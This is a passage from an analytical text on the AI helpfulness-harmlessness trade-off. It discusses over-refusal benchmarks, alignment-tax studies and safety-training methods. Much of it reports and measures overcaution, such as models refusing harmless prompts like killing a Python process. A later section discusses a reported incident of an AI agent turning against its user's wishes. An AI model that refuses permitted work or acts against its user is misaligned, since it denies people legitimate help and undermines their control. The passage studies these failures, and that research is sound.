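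A single pair of scores can't replace the curve. Suppose an assistant refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, and after retraining it refuses 95% and 30%. It has become safer and less helpful, but it could have moved along its old curve or landed on a better or worse one. To tell which, we need to know how many harmless requests the old assistant would have refused if it had been strict enough to refuse 95% of the harmful ones.

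### Stricter, or better at telling the difference?

Signal detection theory gives a way to estimate this when nobody has trained the whole series. Engineers developed it for radar, where an operator who reports every flicker on the screen will catch all the aircraft and raise many false alarms. Psychologists later used it to separate how well people can perceive something from how ready they are to say that they have perceived it. For an assistant, the measure is

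$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of harmful requests it refuses, $F$ is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal (bell) curve. For example, $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. An assistant that refuses at random has $H=F$ and so a $d'$ of 0, however often it refuses.

Here are three imaginary assistants:

| Assistant | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $d'$ |
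|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 |
| B | 95% | 30% | 1.64 + 0.52 = 2.17 |
| C | 95% | 10% | 1.64 + 1.28 = 2.93 |

B is mostly a stricter version of A. The formula predicts that A would refuse 32% of harmless requests if it became strict enough to refuse 95% of harmful ones without getting any better at recognising them, which is close to the 30% that B refuses. C refuses as many harmful requests as B but only 10% of harmless ones, so its training produced a better trade-off curve. C still faces a trade-off, because making it refuse 99% of harmful requests would raise its refusals of harmless ones to about 27%.

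The gap between A and B is also too small to distinguish from chance. With 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, the margin of error on A's $d'$ is about ±0.3. The gap between A and C is 0.8, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The formula assumes that an assistant gives each request a single internal score for how harmful it looks, and refuses whenever the score passes a threshold. It also assumes that the scores of harmful requests and of harmless ones each follow a bell curve, that the two curves are equally wide, and that making the assistant stricter only lowers the threshold.

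These assumptions may not hold for a language model. Suppose the scores of harmful requests were 1.5 times as spread out as those of harmless ones. If an assistant went from refusing 20% of harmless requests to 30% only by becoming stricter, its $d'$ would appear to fall by about 0.1, twice the difference between A and B. An assistant may also have different thresholds for different subjects, and be lenient on chemistry but strict on religion. The formula gives no finite value when an assistant refuses all the harmful requests or none of the harmless ones, because $z(1)$ and $z(0)$ are infinite. And $d'$ depends on the prompts as well as the assistant, because easy prompts raise it for every assistant. It is a good check on whether two pairs of refusal rates really differ, but a measured curve is better evidence.

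### XSTest and OR-Bench

The two best-known tests of over-refusal differ mainly in how they were made. XSTest, which Chehbouni and colleagues used on the 2022 data, is a small, handwritten set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes the answer from Llama 2, an older Meta model, which refused to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

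Mistakes like this have become rare. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which collects the answers of 81 models, marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. A model that does well on the test may still refuse harmless requests that are subtler than a pun.

OR-Bench is far larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts, because language models wrote them. The models produced harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and other models then removed any that remained unsafe. The test also has around 650 harmful prompts, but they aren't matched one-to-one with the harmless ones, and their small number makes the safety result much less precise. For one model in Al Hasan and Biswas's study, the margin of error was 0.04 percentage points on harmless prompts and 3.5 points on harmful ones. The harmless labels also depend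 on the judgement of the models that did the filtering.

Both tests need a way to decide what counts as a refusal. The easiest is to search for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". But this method counts a response that says "sorry to hear about your loss" and then gives excellent advice as a refusal, and it counts a page of vague remarks as an answer. Chehbouni and colleagues had the same difficulty with confused apologies.

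Many researchers now use another language model to judge the answers. Al Hasan and Biswas used two such judges, a Llama model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, to sort answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The judges agreed almost perfectly on how often each assistant refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.99), but much less on how often it gave harmful help (0.36). In one test, the Llama judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to toxic prompts as unsafe, while the Qwen judge rated 1.12% as unsafe. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that came with a disclaimer or gave partial help. Measurements of over-refusal are therefore fairly reliable, but a tenfold difference in measured harm could come entirely from the choice of judge.

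Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of the answers. An assistant that replies to every harmless request with two bland sentences has an over-refusal rate of zero, so the experiment above needs separate ratings of helpfulness.

These tests also give each prompt in only one wording, but an assistant may accept a request in one wording and refuse it in another. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 harmless prompts from existing tests, had each one reworded five times, and filtered the results down to about 10,000 prompts. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, each refused 4.7% of them, so they would have scored the same on an ordinary test. But 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as severe contradictions of its other decisions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

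That hundredfold difference exaggerates a modest gap between the models. For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then scored how differently the model processed the two prompts in each pair, based on its internal representation of the words, its predictions, and the probability it assigned to the text. They counted a score of 0.75 or more as severe, which was just above Mistral's average of 0.737 but well above Qwen's 0.670, so a small difference in average scores produced a large difference in the number of severe cases. The similar prompts came from everything the model had accepted and weren't always rewordings of the same request. The researchers also identified refusals by keyword.

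Even so, the study gives a good reason to test each request in several wordings. The simplest measure would be the share of requests that an assistant answers in some wordings and refuses in others. However, a researcher who treats six wordings of one request as six independent requests will report margins of error that are too small.

### Why comparing different models doesn't settle it

Because training a series of models is expensive, many papers compare existing models and look for a correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness. If the most helpful models are the least harmless, the authors conclude that the goals conflict.

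*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for preference models. The researchers collected about 3,200 prompts from real users, covering 37 kinds of ordinary task and 12 kinds of harmful request, and had 14 language models answer them. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. A preference model then had to pick the better answer from a pair or, in a harder version called best-of-N, rank the best answer above several worse ones. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choices on 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs, so the answer key is uncertain. One advantage of the benchmark is that a preference model has to find the better answer even when both are harmless, so not every refusal counts as equally good.

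Zhou and colleagues ranked the top ten preference models once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.57, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (identical orders). They took this as a sign of a trade-off between the two goals.

Most of the effect probably comes from looking only at the top ten. The leaderboard ranks models by their average over both goals. A model that is mediocre at judging either helpfulness or harmlessness can reach the top ten only if it is very good at judging the other, and models that are poor at both never appear. Selecting on the average produces a negative correlation even between unrelated skills. Across all 19 models in the paper's results, the correlation is about +0.67. Preference models that are better at judging one tend to be better at judging the other, as one would expect if some are larger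 or better trained.

The figure of +0.67 doesn't prove that there is no trade-off, either. Assistant C refuses more harmful requests than A and fewer harmless ones, so safety and helpfulness rise together across those two models, but making C stricter will still reduce its helpfulness. Models from different companies differ in size, data, training method and purpose, and a correlation between them mixes the effects of all these. Eurus-RM-7B, one of the best models for helpfulness in RMB, was built for difficult reasoning problems, so its middling score on harmlessness may only mean that its developers were focusing on reasoning.

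Al Hasan and Biswas ran a larger comparison of the same type and reached the opposite conclusion. They gave 21 open models four sets of prompts, including XSTest and OR-Bench, and collected more than seven million answers. On OR-Bench, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and giving harmful help was −0.03, practically zero. They concluded that the two failures are independent and that safety therefore "is a two-dimensional property" that no single score can describe.

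The zero correlation depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a small model built for Hindi, refused 41% of the harmless prompts but still gave harmful answers to 12% of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the paper's results is about −0.38. The remaining models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer harmful answers, though with so few models this could still be chance.

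The individual results are more useful than the correlation. The last column below shows $d'$ calculated from them, where an answer to a harmful prompt counts as a success unless the judge called it unsafe.

| Model, on OR-Bench | Harmless refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
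| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 4.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |

Much of the difference between Llama-3-8B, which is strict, and DeepSeek-R1-7B, which is permissive, is in their thresholds for refusing. Qwen-2.5-7B is about the same size as Llama-3-8B and similarly safe, but it refuses far fewer harmless prompts. A model of that size could therefore avoid most of Llama-3-8B's over-refusal, at least on these prompts. The comparison doesn't show what Qwen's developers did differently. It also depends on very few cases, since a single answer is 0.16% of the harmful prompts. OR-Bench has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained later models on prompts like these.

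Al Hasan and Biswas also argue that each company's training makes its family of models consistently cautious, like Llama, or permissive, like Qwen. Their numbers fit this only loosely. Llama 3.1 refused two thirds fewer harmless OR-Bench prompts than Llama 3, with hardly any change in safety. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but answered 4.4% of harmful ones unsafely, which puts it closer to the permissive end.

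An average over all prompts also doesn't show which groups of people are most affected by unnecessary refusals. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate. When a user told Llama-3-8B that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, the model replied that it couldn't write anything discriminatory. Chehbouni and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on the 2022 data.

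The XSTest figures in the study are probably too low. All of them are whole multiples of 1/450, which suggests that the researchers divided by all 450 prompts instead of by the 250 safe or 200 unsafe ones. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the safe prompts, not 4.2%. The ranking of the models would stay the same, but comparing these rates with another paper's would be misleading.

### Where current assistants stand

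The most recent attempt to compare leading assistants on both goals is the Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes it as a combination of five tests, including a version of OR-Bench and a new test of whether models still refuse when users try to trick them. The index combines the share of harmful requests an assistant refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers because, as the company points out, a model could otherwise rank first by refusing everything. Refusals of harmful requests get more weight.

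The choice of weight can decide which assistant scores higher. In a weighted average, assistant A scores 85% and B scores 82.5% when both shares count equally. When refusals count twice as much, they tie at 86.7%, and when refusals count three times as much, B is ahead. A reader who cares about over-refusal should therefore look at the two shares separately. Scale Labs, which runs FORTRESS, another test the index draws on, publishes separate scores for risk and over-refusal.

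The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This makes the scores easier to agree on, but it also excludes the requests where a trade-off is most likely to be fundamental. A perfect score would show that an assistant can tell clearly harmful requests from similar harmless ones, but not how it handles a question that a nurse and a poisoner might both ask.

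Artificial Analysis also plots the index, and the refusal rate alone, against each model's general intelligence score. These charts are useful to a buyer who wants a model that is both capable and safe. But like RMB, they can't show how much making a model safer reduces its capability, because the models differ in other ways too. The company also tested proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but ran open models without any safety filter, to copy what a determined attacker would face. A lower score for an open model may therefore reflect the missing filter rather than the model's training.

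Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026, Section 8) reports that the model refused 0.06% of benign requests, compared with 0.71% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview gained on one goal and lost on the other, which looks like a move along the frontier. The formula gives a $d'$ of about 5.3 for Mythos Preview and 4.9 for Opus 4.6, so the new model may also have become slightly better at telling the requests apart. But almost all of the loss came from requests about illegal drugs, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A single threshold doesn't describe a loss this concentrated, which looks more like a specific gap in the model's training.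 Anthropic could perhaps close that gap without making the model more cautious about anything else.

Later models moved in both directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refuses benign requests on sensitive topics but gives undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The model handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions in the prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website, so part of its caution depends on where people use it. Claude Sonnet 5 moved the other way in Anthropic's tests of computer security work, refusing malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refusing more legitimate ones. That could be the step from A to B, little more than a stricter threshold. By contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept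 a high rate of harmless responses while its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model.

These cards compare each model with its predecessors, which differ from it in much more than safety training. Anthropic does have the right control, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. It gives some outside evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training, but it does this to find out how dangerous the model could be rather than to measure the trade-off.

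A refusal rate below 1% also doesn't tell users how often they will be turned away, because some safeguards now operate outside the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass requests on certain topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The 5% includes sessions the company meant to catch, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. Still, it is far above the over-refusal rates in the system cards, and a test that queries the model without these safeguards would count none of those sessions.

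Like the filter that Bai and colleagues' detector made possible, these safeguards put the trade-off where a company can adjust it quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August, two months after the launch, Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The number of blocks could fall because the threshold is looser or because the filter recognises dangerous biology better. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the share of dangerous requests that the filter caught before and after the change.

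## Does safety training damage other abilities?

Safety training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses for everything it does. An assistant could therefore get worse at French while learning to refuse requests for poison, even though its developers wanted only the refusals. By contrast, a company can loosen a filter outside the model without changing what the model knows.

### How a model forgets

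For each batch of training examples, the algorithm calculates a gradient, which lists how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. The update moves a weight that helps the model recognise a request for poison even if that weight also helps it translate French. During pretraining, more French text would soon have pushed the weight back. A safety dataset contains little or no French, so nothing corrects the error, and after many updates the translations get worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it in neural networks since at least the 1990s.

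*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* approximates the effect of one small update on an old skill. With an ordinary training step, this becomes:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \;\approx\; \langle g_{\text{old}}, \Delta\theta \rangle \;=\; -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{old}},\, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ is the loss on the old skill, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the gradients for the old skill and for safety, and $\eta$ is the step size. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If $\langle g_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$ is positive, the safety step also improves the old skill. If it is negative, the step worsens the old skill, and if it is zero, a small step does not change it.

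This formula isn't specific to harm. Training on gardening advice could also produce a gradient that worsens the model's French. To test whether harmlessness causes a loss, researchers can train a copy of the model for equally long on neutral data in the same format. If the copy loses as much, harmlessness isn't the cause. They can also mix data from earlier training into the safety training. If the loss vanishes and the model ends up just as safe, the loss came from forgetting rather than from a conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness.

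Kim and colleagues came close to running the neutral-data test. When they trained models on small selected portions of Anthropic's data, the helpfulness comparisons did about as much damage as the harmlessness comparisons did.

### InstructGPT and the return of the old data

A well-known case of an alignment tax is InstructGPT, which in 2022 did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. To repair the damage, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for still predicting pretraining text:

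$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big] \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The first part is the usual reward and penalty. In the second part, $x$ is a piece of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. The table shows scores out of 100 for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included some solved examples.

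| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Training on the pretraining text recovered all the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, the resulting model scored higher than GPT-3.

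Without solved examples, scores on DROP hardly recovered. GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model trained with RLHF alone 13.1 and the repaired model 15.2. A version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate written answers also scored just 15.8, but with solved examples it scored 35.9, slightly more than GPT-3 did with them, so it could evidently still do the task. DROP compares the words of an answer with a short target such as "25 to 44", so a correct answer loses marks if it is written as a full sentence. Some of the fall in scores was therefore probably due to a change in style rather than a loss of ability.

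Harmlessness can't have been the main cause of these losses. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful, and the finished model usually followed harmful instructions. Its alignment tax came mostly from training it to be helpful. RLHF doesn't inevitably cause such losses, since Anthropic's larger models improved on most of their benchmarks in the same year.

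Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on their 1.3B model by increasing $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Even when they raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty limits useful and harmful changes alike, while training on examples of the old text protects the particular skills that the text requires.

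The repair doubled the training time and, in the 1.3B model, undid much of the improvement in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, 52% of that model's answers were both true and informative after RLHF alone, but only 29% were with the pretraining text added. Internet text contains many of the falsehoods covered by the test.

### Averaging the weights

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for a way to reduce the loss of abilities without using the original pretraining data, which most developers of open models never publish. They took OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining data is public, taught it to follow instructions, and then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and learned to imitate the answer to each prompt that a preference model scored highest. As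 these scores rose, the model steadily got worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its common-sense question answering improved at first and then got worse.

The remedy that worked best was remarkably simple. Lin and colleagues took the weights from before RLHF, $\theta_0$, and the weights from after it, $\theta$, and averaged them:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

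If a weight was 0.30 before RLHF and 0.40 afterwards, setting $\alpha$ at 0.5 gives 0.35. Varying $\alpha$ produced a whole curve of models from a single training run. This curve lay above nearly all the curves produced by stopping early, penalising changes to the weights or training only a small number of added weights. All of these methods reduced forgetting but also reduced the reward.

Averaging beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even though Lin and colleagues used up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. They argue that this was still only a tiny fraction of the model's original training data, so it left out many of the skills the model had learned.

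Some layers mattered more than others. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the old skills improved. Early layers represent basic features of words, which translation and polite conversation both need, so the two sets of weights may have complemented each other. They therefore let the ratio differ between the early, middle and late layers. When they applied this to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model, its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 on a helpfulness test from 8.1% to 9.3%.

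An improvement on both sides means the original Zephyr wasn't on the frontier, so at least part of its tax was an artefact. Lin and colleagues say some tax remained. They recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.2, which they found reduced the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, the model then keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made. That is surprisingly little, so the ratio may actually refer to the other set of weights. The experiment also can't show how much of the forgetting came from training for harmlessness, because the training data combined it with helpfulness.

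### A thousand refusals and a 31-point fall

The largest loss of ability in this literature is in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Reasoning training had made the model much better at mathematics and science but also much more willing to answer harmful questions. They then trained it for five passes through 1,000 safety examples of one of two kinds.

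Every example in DirectRefusal, a dataset made for the study, has the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, an existing dataset, the model reasons at length about the request and its possible harm before it refuses. The table's reasoning average covers AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH500 (a set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (a graduate-level science test).

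| Model | Reasoning average | MATH500 | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 40.8% | 65.2% | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 91.6% | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 48.8% | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 87.4% | 51.5% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated the model's harmful answers but lowered its reasoning score by 31 points, to below its level before reasoning training. Training with SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the score by 7 points. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

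A more ordinary explanation is that the model may have learned from the short refusals to stop thinking before it answers, which would severely hurt its competition mathematics. Over five passes, it saw the same one-line thought 5,000 times and never saw an example of long reasoning. Huang and colleagues did not report how long the model reasoned on the mathematics problems after this training, so the explanation remains a guess. A good control would be to train the same model on 1,000 harmless questions with an equally short, fixed thought. If its mathematics score also fell by 31 points, the short thought would be enough to explain the loss without the refusals.

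SafeChain's smaller loss fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the SafeChain model was also far less safe. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites some evidence against the explanation, a finding that safety training with shorter reasoning gives a better trade-off. Perhaps brief reasoning does little harm when it varies with the request, and the damage comes from repeating one fixed sentence.

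Results from two other reasoning models, also with 32 billion parameters, help separate the effect of safety from the side effects of training. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score by 8 points, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model lost ability without becoming safer, so an increase in safety can't have caused the loss. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point after training on SafeChain, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the smaller model's own writing. But the smaller model's share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so it had also learned less.

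The measure of harm is also somewhat suspect. One of the "harmful" questions Huang and colleagues print is what the F-word is in Spanish. The original model reasoned at length and gave the right word, which the automatic judge marked as offensive. The DirectRefusal model declined to answer. The study did not test for over-refusal, so some of the apparent gain in safety may come from refusals like this one.

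### Steering around the old skills

If forgetting happens because the safety gradient conflicts with the gradients for old skills, developers could remove the part of each update that conflicts. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* does this with a method called orthogonal gradient projection. The researchers calculate gradients on small sets of general examples, turn them into perpendicular directions of length 1, and put these in the columns of a matrix $U$. They then replace the safety gradient with

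$$\tilde{g}_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U\,(U^{\top} g_{\text{safe}})$$

In a hypothetical model with two weights, the gradient of the French loss is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has length 1, and the gradient of the safety loss is $(1,\,-2)$. Multiplying these entry by entry and adding gives $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$, which is negative, so the gradients conflict. An ordinary safety update with a step size of 0.1 reduces the safety loss by about 0.5 and increases the French loss by about 0.1.

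To project the gradient, we subtract $-1 \times (0.6,\,0.8)$ from $(1,\,-2)$, which leaves $(1.6,\,-1.2)$. Its product with the French gradient is $0.96 - 0.96 = 0$. The new update reduces the safety loss by about 0.4 and leaves French unchanged. Avoiding the damage to French reduces that step's progress on safety by a fifth. If the two gradients had pointed in exactly opposite directions, nothing would have been left, and the model couldn't have become safer without harming its French. A real model has billions of weights, so there is nearly always another direction to move in. The formula also removes any overlap that would have *helped* French.

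The approximation holds only for small steps, and the gradients change as the model does, so the researchers recalculated the protected directions every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training. They used just two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with about 200 examples for each. The safety training used 10,000 examples, first as answers to imitate and then as comparisons for DPO.

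| Model | Following instructions (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Resisting harmful requests (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before safety training | 64.3 | 73.5 | 44.8 |
| Ordinary safety training | 51.9 | 72.1 | 95.5 |
| With general data mixed in | 56.9 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| With projection | 64.0 | 70.6 | 97.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before safety training | 67.3 | 71.1 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary safety training | 43.3 | 69.0 | 99.9 |
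| With general data mixed in | 59.2 | 66.7 | 75.7 |
| With projection | 57.7 | 70.0 | 94.5 |

Projection reduced Qwen's loss in instruction following from 12 points to less than half a point, with no drop in StrongREJECT. But Qwen still lost 3 points on MMLU, more than it lost with ordinary training. With projection, Llama still lost 10 points in instruction following and was also less safe than with ordinary training, particularly on a test of toxic conversations, where its safety score was 46 instead of 59. Some of the ability Llama recovered may have come from learning less about safety.

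Mixing in general data worked less well than the InstructGPT results would suggest. It recovered some of the ability to follow instructions, but safety fell by more than 20 points in both models. This wasn't a fair test of mixing in the models' original training data, because the 10,000 general examples were a public set of ordinary requests and answers. Weight averaging also recovered some of the ability to follow instructions but reduced safety. In Qwen, it brought IFEval back to 60.4 but lowered StrongREJECT to 73.4.

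A low score on these tests can reflect over-refusal as well as lost capability. In the study, one version of Llama, for which the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, scored 10% on GPQA, where each question has four options. A model with no knowledge of science would get about 25% by guessing, so this one was probably refusing to answer or failing to choose an option.

Projection protects only the skills that researchers choose to include. In a run that protected helpfulness alone, Qwen's score on a test of obscure facts fell from 3.3% to 1.9%, and protecting truthfulness as well brought it back to 3.4%. Projection also lengthened the imitation stage from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. The researchers tested models from 0.5B to 8B parameters, so we can't tell from these results how well it works on far larger commercial models.

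In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) limit the change in a different way. They argue that refusing takes only a few words, so safety training should change the probabilities of those words and leave the rest alone. They compare a model's internal activity on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. The difference gives a "refusal direction", and adding it to the model's activity produces a version that refuses everything, including harmless requests. They use this version as a teacher and find the 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) whose probability it raises most consistently compared with the original model.

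Finally, the model writes answers to just 100 harmful requests, and training pulls its probabilities towards the teacher's for those 50 tokens only:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

$S$ is the set of 50 tokens, and $p_s(v)$ and $p_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the model being trained and the teacher, respectively, assign to token $v$. The general score below is an average over five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

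| Model | Harmful requests that succeed | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% → 0.91% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% → 1.48% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% → 4.06% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% → 3.54% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The largest average loss is less than a point. All four models were fairly safe to begin with, though, and Llama-3-8B hardly changed, so it was unlikely to forget much. The averages also hide a small but consistent loss on AlpacaEval, the test closest to everyday helpfulness, where all four models dropped by between 0.9 and 2 points. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose only because it improved at mathematics and coding. Oddly, none of the study's twelve benchmarks measures over-refusal, even though the teacher refuses everything.

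As a baseline for SafeSteer, Li and colleagues trained the same models with DPO on an equal mixture of helpfulness and safety comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval score fell from 96 to 59, and harmful requests succeeded more often, 8.9% of the time instead of 4.6%. As with LIMO32B, the training damaged the model without making it safer. A developer who had measured only the loss of helpfulness could easily have concluded that the model was less helpful because it was safer.

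### A possible cost that benchmarks miss

The methods above aim to protect abilities that tests can score. A more speculative cost concerns agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* (simeon_c, November 2026), a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an AI agent that turned against the wishes of the author's cofounder, Davidad. The author attributes this behaviour directly to the guardrails that stop people misusing the model.

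These guardrails have to withstand persistent, highly skilled attempts to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to do so more reliably than any human could. simeon_c thinks that training a model to this standard makes it treat anything near a forbidden subject as a threat, including legitimate work for its own user. An agent trained this way might not only refuse such work but also take drastic steps against the user. If so, protecting a model against misuse makes it more misaligned, especially in fields such as computer security.

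The post's evidence is a reported incident that could have other explanations, such as a false alarm from a filter or a badly specified task. The post contains no measurements, but simeon_c predicts that agents will act against their users more often as tasks get closer to cybersecurity, with a steep rise near that end. Researchers could test this by writing tasks that range from plainly unrelated to nearly cybersecurity and counting how often an agent acts against its user in each.

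To tell whether the guardrails caused a steep rise, researchers would also have to run the same tasks on a version of the model with weaker guardrails, because security tasks might provoke such behaviour in any agent. simeon_c's post proposes this comparison, along with testing filters of varying strictness. It suggests that filters outside the model might also contribute to the problem if they shut an agent down mid-task.

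simeon_c already favours removing most cybersecurity safeguards, while keeping the external filters against biological weapons. That would be a drastic step to take on the strength of one incident, as the post partly concedes by calling for experiments first. But the possible cost is a real gap in the measurements. The benchmarks in the studies above mostly pose single questions and score single answers, so an agent could pass all of them and still work against its user halfway through a long task.

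## Changing the harm labels: Constitutional AI

Anthropic's assistant refused sensitive questions that it could have answered. Forgetting can explain why an assistant gets worse at French, but it doesn't explain these refusals. The company's researchers attributed them to their harm labels, which had rewarded evasive answers. If the researchers were right, better labels should produce an assistant that is just as harmless and more helpful.

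Later in 2022, many of the same researchers kept the human judgements of helpfulness but replaced all the human judgements of harm with an AI model's (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, *Constitutional AI*). People still set the standard by writing a short list of principles, which the researchers called a constitution. This was the first direct test of whether the trade-off was an artefact of the labels.

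### One request through the method

Training starts with a helpful-only model. Someone asks it for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. The researchers ask the model how its answer is harmful, and it writes in a critique that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the revised answer, the model advises strongly against the hack, explains why, and warns of legal trouble.

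The model critiques and revises its response four times for each request, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised without a critique.

The researchers then train a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests. The model therefore learns to explain its objections before any reinforcement learning begins. The earlier harmlessness data contained almost no examples of such explanations.

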